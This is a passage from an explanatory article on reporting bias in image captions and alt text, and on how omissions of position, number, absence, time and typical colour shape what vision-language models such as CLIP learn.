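Adobe goes further and asks for facts that captioners usually omit. Its recommended keywords include the number of people ("one person", "three people"), the setting ("indoors", "outdoors", "day", "night") and the camera angle. For a photograph of an older woman flexing her muscles on a beach, the first ten keywords include both "one person" and "Caucasian". Few captioners would write either, because "a woman" already implies one person and many English-speaking captioners take whiteness for granted. Adobe also suggests the keyword "alone", which means that nobody else is in the picture. This is one of the few absences that sellers have a commercial reason to mention. Another is the lack of people on an empty street, which they could tag "no people".

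In another of Adobe's examples, an illustration shows one woman in a face mask and gloves looking through a microscope. The keywords include "one person", but the recommended title, "Women in a laboratory with face masks and gloves", wrongly implies more than one. A crawler that collects alt text will pick up whatever the agency has put in that field. If that is only the title, the dataset loses the correct count and, in this example, gets a false one.

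Keywords such as "woman", "table" and "indoors" identify what is in a picture but not how the things relate to each other, so even a complete list can't teach a model what is to the left of what. Keywords may also name things that aren't in the picture. Shutterstock's example of a bad list, for a pattern showing a dog and some flowers, includes "cats", "people", "doctor" and "Husky". Both agencies ban irrelevant keywords, and Shutterstock regularly checks its collection for them, but sellers have an incentive to add words that make their pictures appear in more searches.

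### What filters remove

Dataset builders filter web text before using it. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe one common method in *LAION-5B*. They built LAION, a public collection of billions of web images with their alt text, which other researchers use to train open contrastive models. They began with some 50 billion pairs from an archive of web pages and used OpenAI's CLIP to measure how well each text matched its image. CLIP represents the text and the image as vectors, whose similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The builders discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored below 0.26, which removed about 90% of the pairs.

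The filter removes file names and the word "image". It probably also removes text that is useful on the page but names nothing in the picture, such as "We're family-friendly", because CLIP would give it a low score. It may also remove captions that say who is in a photograph and when it was taken. The texts that pass resemble what CLIP learned from earlier web captions, so any habits those captions share can carry over into the new dataset.

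Filtering by similarity cannot restore what the writer left out. The threshold removes text that has too little to do with the picture, but it doesn't require text to cover any minimum amount of the picture. The text "a dog" may therefore pass the filter when paired with a photograph of a dog on a crowded beach, although it omits the crowd, the sea and the number of people.

Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018) rewrote the alt text as well as filtering it when they built Google's Conceptual Captions, a smaller dataset of about three million pairs. They wanted captions that a model could predict from the image, and nobody can tell from the pixels alone that a concert took place in Franklin, Tennessee. They kept only alt text with sentence-like features such as a noun, a determiner ("a" or "the") and a preposition, which excludes most keyword lists. They then replaced names with general terms,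 so alt text about Justin Timberlake performing at a named festival became "pop artist performs at the festival in a city". They also removed dates, places and certain noun modifiers, including numbers.

Rewriting the caption makes the remaining words easier to learn, but it removes some of what the writer thought worth saying and adds nothing the writer thought too obvious to say. The rewritten caption therefore gives the model less information than the original did. Filtering out text that isn't a sentence also removes the type of text in which sellers record "one person" or "outdoors".

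### How rare the missing information is

Kamath and colleagues estimated how often captions express position, number, absence and time in COCO and in the English part of LAION, which has about two billion image-caption pairs. They searched each dataset for the same words as in their caption experiment. For each kind of information, they then checked 100 matches by hand to see how many contained it and referred to something visible. Multiplying the share of captions that matched by the share of checked matches that met both criteria gives an estimate of the true rate. The table shows the results of both steps as percentages of all captions.

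| Information in the caption | LAION, word found | LAION, estimated true rate | COCO, word found | COCO, estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Number | 8.8 | 1.7 | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| Absence | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Time | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

As the two LAION columns show, nearly 9% of LAION captions contain a number from two to ten, but only about one in five of those gives a count of something in the picture. In COCO, almost all captions with such a number do. A model trained on LAION therefore rarely sees a number word, and when it does, the word usually doesn't describe how many things are in the picture.

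Even at a rate of 0.1%, a collection of this size has about two million captions that mention position, compared with some tens of thousands in COCO. The table doesn't show whether a model can learn from that many examples when they are spread so thinly.

The estimates are rough. If 19 of the 100 captions that Kamath and colleagues checked for number were genuine, which is about what their figures imply, the true share could easily be anywhere from 12% to 28%. The rate for number in LAION, estimated at 1.7%, would then be between about 1.1% and 2.4%. The smallest rates are also rounded to one decimal place, so "0.1%" could mean anything from 0.05% to 0.15%.

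The narrow word lists also lower the estimates, as they did in the caption experiment. They contain only "before" and "after" for time, and only two to ten for number. "One person", "alone" and "no people" would not count towards number or absence, so the search would miss the useful part of stock keywords. Kamath and colleagues read samples of the data to check for missing important words, but they chose the list to match the few expressions used in the tests they later gave to models.

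How much of the low LAION rate comes from reporting bias is also unclear. Kamath and colleagues treat LAION as a record of what people write by default, since nobody gave the writers instructions. But many web authors do follow instructions, from W3C, Google or the agency that sells their photographs, and many aren't trying to describe a picture. The CLIP filter then removes most of what they write. At least three things therefore affect the rates in the table: what writers consider too obvious to mention, what alt text is for, and what the filter lets through. Their combined effect is what matters for training a model. COCO is a better guide to how people describe pictures when left to themselves, although its instructions banned writing about the past and future.

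COCO's figures depend on who writes the captions. Its 10.4% for number is less than half the 23% that Kamath and colleagues' own captioners reached under the same instructions, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Pictures that nobody takes

Even a perfect record of every caption would not reveal how often people mention a thing, because the figures also depend on which pictures exist. If something is visible in a share *v* of the pictures and its mention rate is *p*, the share of captions that contain it is

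$$r = v\,p$$

The table gives only *r*. COCO's 10.4% for number could mean that a quarter of the photographs contain several things worth counting and people count them 42% of the time, or that three-quarters do and people count them 14% of the time. Kamath and colleagues cite the shortage of COCO pictures with more than two of anything as the reason for studying reporting bias in the choice of images as well as in text.

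People choose what to photograph for some of the same reasons that they choose what to say. Someone who photographs the crowd at a match probably doesn't photograph the empty stand the following Tuesday. Stock photographers choose with a buyer in mind, and Shutterstock assumes in its advice that they "research topics that are in high demand". They also arrange what they photograph, setting clocks to about ten past ten and filling wine glasses partway. Web authors then narrow the selection further, since any picture they treat as decoration has empty alt text and never enters a training set.

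Selection affects some kinds of missing information more than others. Every photograph lacks countless things and shows a moment that had a before and an after, so *v* is close to 1 for absence and time, and low rates must come from the text. Position needs only two objects in the frame. But a model needs pictures of seven things to learn what seven looks like, and asking captioners to count will not provide those pictures if most of the photographs show one or two things.

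## How does an omission in the text become a gap in the model?

When the caption of a banana photograph omits the word "yellow", the bananas may be green, or the captioner may have thought their colour too obvious to mention. Whether the omission leaves a gap in the model depends on how training treats missing words and whether captions of other pictures supply the missing information.

### What is there and what people mention

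Misra and colleagues built a classifier that allows for both explanations of a missing word. For each word and each image *I* it computes

$$P(\text{mentioned}\mid I)=P(\text{mentioned}\mid\text{present},I)\,P(\text{present}\mid I)+P(\text{mentioned}\mid\text{absent},I)\,P(\text{absent}\mid I)$$

The probability that a caption mentions something, given that it is present, is the mention rate for that particular picture, which Misra and colleagues call relevance. The last product accounts for captioners who use the word for something that isn't there, and it is usually small.

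Suppose the network gives a 95% chance that something in the picture is yellow, and a 2% chance that a captioner would mention it. The predicted chance of a mention is about 1.9%, so a caption without "yellow" fits the prediction well. An ordinary classifier has a single output per word, so it could fit the same caption only by lowering its probability for "yellow".

One network computes presence and relevance from the same image features. Training compares only the combined prediction with the captions, so nobody has to label what the pictures contain. For COCO, Misra and colleagues used the 1,000 most common words in the captions and about 80,000 training images.

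They added the split to two existing classifiers, a simple one and a stronger one that examines many regions of the image. The table gives mean average precision, which measures how near the top the right images come when all the test images are ranked by the classifier's output for a word. The score is averaged over words, and a perfect score is 100. The "presence" column uses only the estimate of what is in the picture, and the "mention" column uses the combined prediction.

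| Right answers taken from | Classifier | Without the split | Presence | Mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | Simple | 29.0 | 31.2 | 32.0 |
| COCO captions | Stronger | 34.0 | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| COCO object labels | Stronger | 63.7 | 66.8 | 66.5 |
| Flickr tags | Stronger | 5.7 | 9.8 | 11.2 |

The split added one to three points on COCO captions. A simple classifier with as many parameters but no split scored 28.4, slightly below the original, so extra parameters don't explain the gain. On Flickr photographs, which users had tagged for their own purposes, the split nearly doubled the score, although all the scores there were low.

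Three of the four rows use captions or tags as the right answers, so they measure how well the classifier predicts people's words. This is why the mention column is ahead in those rows. Only the row that uses object labels measures how well the classifier predicts what is in the picture. In that row, the presence estimate scored 3.1 points above the unsplit classifier but only 0.3 above the mention estimate. Misra and colleagues attribute the small difference to the choice of objects, which captioners seldom omit when they are large. A network trained directly on the object labels reached 76.3, so the split recovered about a quarter of the points lost by training on captions.

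Captions alone cannot show whether the network has correctly divided a prediction between presence and relevance, because training checks only the combined result. If captioners write "yellow" for 2% of banana pictures, every banana may be yellow and captioners may mention the colour 2% of the time, or only 2% of the bananas may be yellow and captioners may always say so. Both explanations predict the captions equally well and have the same loss, as does any other combination that gives 2%.

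Training therefore needs something besides the captions to favour one account. Misra and colleagues made four passes through the training data, and for the first two they fixed the relevance estimate so that "mentioned" and "present" meant the same thing. The model was first trained as if anything captioners left out was absent, and later passes could relax that assumption. Without such a start, the network could even swap the meanings of "present" and "absent" and still make the same predictions.

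Using a single presence estimate for "yellow" across all kinds of objects probably also helps. If captioners mention yellow raincoats and yellow scooters, the estimate will tend to be high for bananas too, and low relevance can then explain why banana captions omit the word. This cannot work for something that people never mention in any caption, because the model then has no captions to learn its presence from.

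### A thousand bananas

Most VLMs have no separate estimate of presence, so an omission affects them differently. Suppose, for example, that a dataset has 1,000 photographs of bananas, 900 yellow and 100 green. Captioners mention "yellow" for 2% of the yellow bananas and "green" for 60% of the green ones.

| | Yellow bananas | Green bananas |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 900 | 100 |
| Caption names the colour | 18 | 60 |
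| Caption has no colour word | 882 | 40 |

Of the 78 colour words in the captions, 60 (77%) are "green", so someone who counted only these words would wrongly conclude that most bananas are green. Of the 922 captions without a colour word, 882 belong to yellow bananas, so the absence of a colour word raises the probability that a banana is yellow from 90% to 95.7%. To use this evidence, a reader or a program has to know that people are more likely to mention a banana's colour when it is green than when it is yellow.

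A generative model has to detect the colour to do well on this dataset, because "green" occurs only with green bananas. In principle it can therefore learn to tell the colours apart even though "yellow" is rare. But when the colour is unclear, its captions will favour "green". If a photograph in poor light is equally likely to show a yellow or a green banana, a model that has learned the captions perfectly will write "yellow" with probability 0.5 × 0.02 = 1% and "green" with probability 0.5 × 0.60 = 30%, and otherwise name no colour. When it does name one, it writes "green" 97% of the time.

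The mention rates differ by a factor of 30, and that factor applies to every photograph. Even if the image makes yellow 95% likely, the model will choose "green" in about three of every five captions that name a colour. "Yellow" becomes the more probable word only when yellow is more than about 97% likely. Training rewards the model for predicting captions, so its output is correct by that standard, but it doesn't show how likely each colour is.

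A contrastive model has a different ideal. If each batch is a random sample of pairs, the softmax loss is lowest when the score of image *I* and text *t* is

$$s(I,t)=\log\frac{P(t\mid I)}{P(t)}+\text{constant}$$

The fraction measures how much more likely the text is with this image than with an image picked at random. "Green" occurs in 6% of the banana captions. For the ambiguous photograph its probability is 30%, so the fraction is 5. "Yellow" occurs in 1.8% of captions and has a probability of 1%, which gives 0.56. The mention rates cancel, because each multiplies both the top and the bottom of its fraction:

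$$\frac{0.5\times0.60}{0.1\times0.60}=5\qquad\qquad\frac{0.5\times0.02}{0.9\times0.02}=0.56$$

The ideal contrastive model still favours "green" over "yellow" by 90 to 10, because a 50% chance of green is five times the usual chance, while a 50% chance of yellow is lower than usual. Multiplying each ratio by the colour's true share, 10% for green and 90% for yellow, would restore the even odds, but the true shares can't be worked out from the captions. Multiplying instead by how often each word occurs in the captions brings back the generative model's 97% for "green".

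The same division can correct a generative model after training. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, found that generative models used to choose captions for images sometimes scored a common phrase higher than the true one. In one example, "people are cooking in a kitchen" was slightly more probable as text than the correct "people are posing in a kitchen". Dividing by the probability of the text improved results on tests whose wrong captions were plausible. *MASS* (2025) proposes the same ratio because a model may give a word high probability only because it often followed the preceding words in training, whether or not it fits the image.

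Lin and colleagues warn that dividing by the text's full probability inflates the scores of rare texts, so they first raise that probability to an exponent between 0 and 1. No exponent in that range would correct the score enough for the ambiguous banana, because the odds in favour of "green" are 30 to 1 without division and still 9 to 1 with full division.

Mention rates cancel in the contrastive score only if captioners name a colour equally often in every picture that shows it, and the results of Misra and colleagues suggest that they don't. Suppose captioners write "yellow" five times as often when a picture shows a yellow bunch of bananas beside a green one as when it shows a yellow bunch alone. The ideal contrastive score for "yellow", before taking the logarithm, will then also be five times as high for the first picture, although the yellow bunch is equally yellow in both. The score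 therefore still partly reflects what captioners find worth mentioning.

### Captions that fit other pictures

The ideal score assumes unlimited data and an encoder that can produce any score. In practice, the model trains on one batch at a time, and a batch may contain false mismatches, which are captions that are also true of pictures other than their own.

A caption that leaves out a detail is true of more pictures. *Towards Reporting Bias in Visual-Language Datasets* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "A dog runs with a tennis ball in its mouth", which fits a dog on grass as well as a dog on snow. If the captioners had mentioned the grass and the snow, neither caption would have fit the other photograph, and the model could have learned the difference from the contrast.

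Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2024), in *FFF*, looked for false mismatches in Conceptual Captions, Google's collection of rewritten alt text. They used CLIP to score every text against every image in batches of about 1,000 pairs, and often found texts that scored higher than the image's own. For example, one photograph of two people singing had the caption "waiting on a cowboy - live music", but another caption in the batch, about a country artist and a pop artist performing on stage, described it better.

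When a model was trained to treat these close matches as true pairs, its accuracy at recognising ImageNet's object classes, without any training on that test, rose from 18.6% to 21.3%. This shows that false mismatches do some harm on web data, but it may overstate the problem for raw alt text, because using general terms such as "pop artist" in place of names makes captions more alike. The matches were also identified with CLIP, so two pictures that differ in a detail CLIP handles badly can be counted as a match.

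False mismatches do much more harm in radiology, where reports on different patients repeat the same statements. Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect on the loss in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*. If *m* texts in a batch are equally true of an image, a model that relies only on the facts can give the image's own text a probability of at most 1/*m*, so its loss cannot fall below log *m*. Suppose the text is "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs) and 64 of the 128 texts in a batch are true of the image. Random guessing gives a loss of log 128, or 4.85, and perfect knowledge of the facts gives log 64, or 4.16. To reduce the loss further, the model has to use something that identifies the specific pair, such as a turn of phrase in the report or a marker on the X-ray.

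The chest X-ray models that Gao and colleagues trained behaved in this way. Their accuracy at recognising diseases rose and then fell, while the training loss kept improving. The part of the X-ray that best matched the text for an enlarged heart was actually the heart 39.4% of the time at the model's peak and 21.3% at the end of training, as the matches drifted towards markers and medical devices.

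Larger batches made the problem worse. At the start of training, a useless push to tell equally true texts apart competes with a useful push to separate true texts from false ones. By Gao and colleagues' formula, if half the texts are true of the image, the useless push is 126 times as strong as the useful one (measured by squared length) in a batch of 128, and about 1,000 times as strong in a batch of 1,024. At 1,024 their models learned almost nothing. Both failures recurred with artificial pictures of two cubes, a sphere and a cylinder, whose captions listed colours, sizes and materials, so medical language is not the cause. When the researchers counted every text that agreed with the image as a match, training remained stable in batches of up to 2,048.

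Contrastive training treats each caption as a mismatch for every other image in its batch, even when the caption is true of some of them. Gao and colleagues argue that web captions are specific enough that this problem nearly vanishes, which fits CLIP's success with batches of 32,768. Captions that state an absence are an exception, much like radiology reports. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) points out that "An image without a turtle" is a correct mismatch for the other images in its batch only if they all contain turtles. So even if people did write down what is missing from their pictures, standard contrastive training would treat most of those true statements as false.

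### Details that no batch requires

To match a caption to its image, a contrastive model needs only enough detail to rule out the other candidates in the batch. If only one photograph in the batch shows a cat and a dog, the words "cat" and "dog" are enough to find it. The phrase "left of" helps only if another photograph shows a cat to the right of a dog.

Such near-duplicates are rare. Kamath and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of LAION captions mention position, so a batch of 32,768 pairs would contain about 33 of them. It is very unlikely that two of the 33 would describe the same objects in opposite arrangements. *SuperCLIP* (2025) makes the same argument about actions, object states and spatial relations. Even when the data contains a useful contrast, the two contrasting captions seldom appear in the same batch unless the batch is extremely large.

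Word order within the caption also contributes to the gap. Kamath and colleagues observed that when captions mention position, number, absence or time, they tend to do so after the main content. By then the caption has named enough to identify the picture, so the model can do well on the training loss while ignoring the rest. Their observation is based on examples they read, not on a count of how often this happens.

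For the same reason, training seldom requires a model to work out which property belongs to which object. A model can match "red cow and purple ghost" to its image by detecting red, purple, a cow and a ghost, unless the batch also contains a purple cow and a red ghost. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes CLIP's failure to distinguish such pairs to the way it compares images with texts, and argues that each encoder does better on its own. If so, the encoders keep some of the information about which property belongs to which object, but the similarity score between image and text doesn't reflect it.

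In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024), Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues tested how readily contrastive training drops detail when an easier cue is available. They assigned a unique number to each image in two collections of captioned photographs, one of them COCO. They printed the number on the picture as a row of handwritten digits and added it to the end of the caption. The numbers were unrelated to the content, and they left the rest of each picture and caption unchanged.

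When the test images and captions included the numbers, models matched them perfectly. Without the numbers, a small model trained from scratch scored zero, and CLIP fine-tuned on the numbered pairs did worse than it had before fine-tuning. When the numbers were only on the images or only in the captions, where they could not help with matching, CLIP's results didn't suffer. So the numbers did damage only because the models needed nothing else to match the pairs.

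Real captions contain nothing as convenient as a serial number, so the experiment shows what the loss permits but not how much detail CLIP loses in ordinary training. Bleeker and colleagues also give a proof that contrastive training on several captions per image never retains everything the captions describe. If one caption calls a car red and another mentions the street, matching the image to the first caption doesn't require the encoder to keep the street. However, the proof assumes that the encoder discards whatever it doesn't need to match the current caption. Actual encoders train on millions of captions that describe different things, and they keep more than they need to match any one caption.

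The loss and the captions are compatible explanations for what VLMs cannot do, though they are sometimes treated as rivals. Captions that seldom mention a detail also seldom provide a contrast in which the detail matters. Some researchers think contrastive training is too easy, so they add deliberately confusing captions or images to each batch. Kamath and colleagues focus on what captions leave out.

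### Why image vectors favour objects

The image encoder has to produce a vector close to the caption's without knowing which parts of the picture the caption mentions. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) call this information imbalance in *Two Effects, One Trigger*. They argue that the encoder does best by giving most weight to what captions of such a picture usually mention, normally the main objects, and less weight to properties that captions mention only occasionally. In the banana example, a vector dominated by yellow would fit the 2% of captions that mention the colour but fit the other 98% worse.

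Schrodi and colleagues measured this effect by comparing how much sharing an object increases the similarity of two images' vectors with how much sharing an attribute does. In most of the 98 contrastive models they examined, sharing an object increased similarity more, although the difference was smaller in models trained on larger datasets.

They argue that how well a model learns a word depends on how likely the word is given the picture, not on how common it is overall. In the English part of LAION, the attribute words they counted were more frequent than the object words, so overall frequency doesn't explain why models learn objects better. "Black" is common across the dataset because so many things are black, but the caption of any particular black thing may well omit it.

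One study tested whether models become biased towards what their captions consistently mention. It used artificial images of handwritten digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour, with captions that listed some of these properties. For each of five models, a different property appeared in every training caption, along with one other chosen at random. Each model became biased towards the property its captions always named, whether or not that was the digit. In another test, every word occurred equally often in the dataset, but captions always named the digit and only sometimes the other properties. The bias towards digits persisted. When captions listed more properties of the same images, the bias shrank and recognition improved.

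Schrodi and colleagues trained three CLIP models on real captions from the web dataset CC12M. One model was trained on full captions, one on half of each caption and one on a quarter. The model trained on full captions was clearly better at finding the right text for an image than the one trained on half. But the captions were cut at random, which is unlike what captioners do, because a random cut is as likely to remove the main object as its colour. The experiment confirms that less complete captions make worse models, but it doesn't show that models fail to learn the particular things people omit.

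However, they also found that a model's bias towards objects did not predict how well it recognised attributes, and that models that were better at objects were generally better at attributes too. Colour may still be readable from a vector that gives it little weight. To choose between "a yellow banana" and "a green banana", a model needs only some trace of the colour in the vector, because the texts are otherwise identical. That trace has less influence when the texts also name different objects.

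Contrastive models also place image vectors and text vectors in separate regions of the space they are supposed to share, which Schrodi and colleagues trace to the same cause. An image can't match a caption whose contents are partly unpredictable, so training reduces the loss more by pushing mismatched pairs apart, and this pushes all images away from all texts. With the digits, the separation disappeared when captions listed every property.

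### Why colour comes back and "before" does not

Even if captioners never wrote "yellow banana", they would still write about yellow taxis, flowers and raincoats. Colours look much the same on different objects. Kamath and colleagues note, for example, that black shoes are approximately the same colour as a black horse. A model can therefore learn "yellow" from captions that mention it, learn "banana" from captions that omit the colour, and combine the two. Colour words are also common. "Black" occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions and "white" in 3%, far more than all the position words that Kamath and colleagues searched for. For these reasons they left typical colours out of their tests.

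Words such as "before" have no consistent appearance that a model could learn in one scene and recognize in another. A stadium before a game looks nothing like a classroom before an exam. The word refers to an event outside the frame, and the visual clues, such as empty seats or unopened papers, depend on the event. If captioners rarely write "before the exam", captions about games won't teach a model to recognize that situation. The few captions that mention time are also spread across many kinds of event, leaving few examples of each.

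"Left of" means the same thing in every image but has no consistent appearance. A cat to the left of a dog shares no colour, texture or shape with a cup to the left of a plate, and swapping the cat and the dog changes only where they are. To recognise the relation, the model has to compare two locations, which captions seldom require.

Some training recipes make position even harder to learn. Bulat and colleagues, like many others, randomly flip their training images left to right and shift the colours slightly to add variety. A slightly shifted yellow is still close to yellow, but a flip puts the cat on the other side of the dog without changing the caption.

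## Do models know the typical colours and properties that nobody mentions?

Typical colours are a good first test of whether models recover what people leave out, because people largely agree on them and a question about them fits on one line. Colour should also be the easiest unstated property to recover, since the same colour words apply to different kinds of object. Most researchers ask in text, without a picture, to test what a model retained from training.

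### Text-only models and green bananas

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, compared the colours of objects with the colours that text and models give them. In Google Books, "green banana" was 332% more frequent than "yellow banana". To establish the true colours, the researchers asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of eleven basic colours. Every batch included spinach as a check, and the researchers accepted a batch only if the worker had rated spinach more than half green. They then converted the ratings to percentages, which made lemons, for example, 73% yellow.

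The resulting Color Dataset groups objects by whether they have one typical colour (such as carrots), a few (such as apples) or can be any colour (such as shirts). The table compares RoBERTa, a 2019 model that learned from text alone, with a word-count method that picks the colour that most often comes directly before the object's name in Google Books.

| Objects | Name follows a colour word | Top colour right, word counts | Top colour right, RoBERTa | RoBERTa's rank correlation with people |
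|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typical colour (198) | 5.6% | 43.9% | 42.9% | 0.48 |
| A few typical colours (208) | 9.7% | 30.3% | 33.2% | 0.50 |
| Any colour (115) | 20.3% | 33.9% | 36.5% | 0.53 |

Writers name a colour least often when an object has only one, as Grice's maxim of quantity predicts. Paik and colleagues also concluded that models do worst on these objects, but the last two columns give conflicting evidence. The correlation compares the model's ranking of all eleven colours with people's. Carrots are almost never blue, grey or pink, so a model can put orange first and still score badly for ranking those colours in the wrong order. RoBERTa picked the top colour correctly most often for single-colour objects, but that comparison isn't fair either, because the top colour is easier to pick when one colour dominates.

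The evidence that text-only models followed the text is stronger. The colour rankings of the best models from three families correlated, on average, at about 0.63 with the word counts and at 0.40 to 0.43 with people's ratings. When Liu and colleagues had RoBERTa complete a sentence about the colour of most bananas, it ranked "green" first.

### What changed with larger models

Liu and colleagues tested text-only models on the same objects. The largest had 540 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as RoBERTa. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "It is known that most carrots have the color", and took the colour word with the highest probability as its answer. In another version, they put five solved examples first. The table shows the percentage of the 198 single-colour objects that each model got right. Using word counts gives 43.9%, and random guessing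 gives about 9%. The sizes of the GPT-3 models are estimates, because OpenAI has not published them.

| Model | Parameters | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 30.8 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 39.9 | 53.5 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 71.2 | 82.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 34.8 | 53.0 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 44.4 | 73.2 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 53.0 | 80.8 |

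These 2022 results show that a model can learn most typical colours from text that rarely states them. Liu and colleagues looked at ten errors by the largest PaLM model and judged only one, calling picnic baskets red, to be a clear mistake. The others involved ambiguous questions or flaws in the dataset. Better models may therefore have little room to improve on this test.

With five solved examples in the prompt, the largest PaLM model gave the correct colour for 160 objects, up from 105 without examples. Five examples can't teach a model the colours of 55 other objects, so it must have known them already. The examples probably made clear that the question was about the ordinary colour, whereas books are more likely to mention an unusual one. A model can therefore score low without examples even when it has learned the colours.

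It is less clear why size helped. As PaLM grew, its answers moved closer to people's ratings and away from the word counts, which suggests that it was doing more than repeating common phrases. But the counts come from Google Books, which isn't what these models trained on, and cover only phrases in which the colour comes right before the object. They leave out sentences such as "bananas turn yellow as they ripen", and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may just be better at remembering longer passages like that. The test also covers only basic colour words for common objects, so it can't show whether size helps with reasoning skills such as counting, or in models that train on short captions.

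### Adding images

Paik and colleagues also tested CLIP. Because it can't fill in a missing word, they trained a small network to predict people's colour ratings from each model's internal vectors, then tested it on objects it had not seen. They scored the predictions by averaging two rank correlations. After training on 311 objects, the network scored 0.64 with CLIP's vectors, 0.55 with RoBERTa's and 0.54 with those of GPT-2, another text-only model. After training on only 13 objects, the scores were closer, at 0.46, 0.43 and 0.41.

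Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, extended the question to shape, material, size and which things appear together. They took the correct answers from Visual Genome, a set of photographs in which annotators had labelled many objects and their attributes. These labels matched the Color Dataset's top colour for 80.2% of single-colour objects, compared with 35.5% for phrases from Wikipedia. Wikipedia's top colour for penguins is blue, because "blue penguin" is the name of a species. Annotators' labels for individual objects therefore seem much less affected by reporting bias than running text is.

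Zhang and colleagues compared BERT, a text-only model, with CLIP and the BERT-based Oscar, which both trained on images as well. They gave all three only text, and trained a simple classifier to read the answers from their internal vectors. On colour, BERT scored 51%, Oscar 63% and CLIP 64%. On material, BERT scored 51% and the other two 63%. On shape, BERT scored 78% and the other two only one or two points more. In a separate test, BERT and Oscar were equally good at ranking nouns by size, at 80% for questions about what is larger and 67 to 68% for what is smaller. One possible reason is that a photograph shows colour and material directly, but how large something looks depends on how far away it is.

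Captions are also a different kind of text from books and encyclopedias, so a model trained on captioned images might owe its advantage to the captions alone. To check this, Zhang and colleagues trained a BERT model from scratch on Oscar's captions, without the images. It matched human colour ratings better than ordinary BERT but not as well as Oscar. A model can therefore learn something about typical colours from captions, even though captioners tend to omit them, and it learns more when it also has the images.

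Zhang and colleagues found that larger versions of these models did no better, and concluded that visual commonsense depends mainly on the data. But their larger models had only a few hundred million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-3 model in the table above, which got a fifth of the single-colour objects right. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that size starts to help in models larger than these.

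### When the captions are wrong about bananas

*Is BERT Blind?* (Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) compared models directly with the captions they had learned from. It counted which colour word most often came right before each noun in LAION's English captions. The most common colour was green for bananas, black for cherries and swans, and red for soil and oranges. Some of this may come from fixed names such as "black cherry", which are a poor guide to the colour of most cherries.

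The researchers then tested the text encoders of CLIP, FLAVA and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on these same LAION captions, without showing them any pictures. They wrote a phrase such as "a photo of a banana" with a placeholder for the colour, inserted each of nine colours in turn, and chose the one that changed the phrase's vector least. The idea comes from the Stroop effect, in which people read the word "red" more slowly when it is printed in blue. BERT didn't need this method because it could fill in the blank directly.

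Alper and colleagues tried ten wordings, and their main results use each model's best-scoring one. The table adds the average over all ten, from their supplement. One test used about 50 everyday words, and the other used 15 fruits and vegetables.

| | Everyday words, best wording | Everyday words, average | Fruit and vegetables, best wording | Fruit and vegetables, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
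| CLIP | 84% | 67% | 80% | 70% |
| OpenCLIP | 94% | 77% | 80% | 66% |
| FLAVA | 88% | 52% | 80% | 47% |
| BERT-large (text only) | 49% | 28% | 47% | 27% |

Counting colour words in LAION's captions scores 55% on the everyday words and 71% on the fruit and vegetables. All three models trained on images beat both scores with their best wordings. Averaged over wordings, CLIP and OpenCLIP still beat the caption counts on everyday words. On fruit and vegetables, they roughly match the counts, and FLAVA scores well below them.

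The average across wordings is the fairer comparison with the captions, since the word count produced only one score. But it may understate what the models have learned, because a model can fail with one wording and succeed with another, as PaLM's results with and without examples suggest. The fruit and vegetable test is also so small that one item changes the score by almost seven points. The advantage over BERT is more certain, because it holds for both the best wording and the average on both tests.

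OpenCLIP is the most informative case because Alper and colleagues counted the very captions it trained on. On everyday words, it beat those captions by 22 points on average. The most likely reason is that it also learned from the images. In training, the loss pulled the vector for "banana" towards the vectors of photographs, most of which presumably showed yellow bananas, whatever the captions said. But the count covers only colours that come right before the noun, so OpenCLIP could also have learned some typical colours from captions that worded them differently.

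Alper and colleagues attribute most of CLIP's remaining errors to ambiguous answers in the test. For instance, the answer for apples was green, but CLIP chose red. Some errors are harder to explain this way, such as choosing brown for cauliflower.

Training with images didn't help on every kind of question. When the answers were cities and countries, BERT-large was right 23% of the time and CLIP less than 1%. The design of the model mattered too. VisualBERT and LXMERT, which process images and text together in one network, scored between 31% and 47% on the two colour tests, not far above BERT's 27% to 35%. This may be because they were trained with images but tested without them. To test LXMERT on text-only questions, *What do Models Learn From Training on More Than Text?* (2022) had to remove the part of the network that processes images.

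### Newer tests, and properties other than colour

Since 2025, researchers have tested a wider range of properties, and some of this work suggests that models learn less from text alone about other perceptual properties than about colour names. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites earlier findings that language models struggle to judge how strongly people associate a single word with sensory and physical experience, although further training on such judgments helps. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) describes language models trained on text with different amounts of visual description. The model trained on 25% visual description correctly answered a question about colour constancy, which is why a white shirt looks white in both daylight and lamplight, while the models trained on more got it wrong. Although this is only one question, it suggests that more description doesn't guarantee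 more understanding.

Training on images seems to help models learn how big objects are, though the evidence is indirect. *How Deep is Love in LLMs' Hearts?* (2025) describes a test in which models matched abstract words to large or small objects. Models trained on images did better, as did larger models. But the test is about metaphor, and a model could do well without having learned the sizes of everyday objects.

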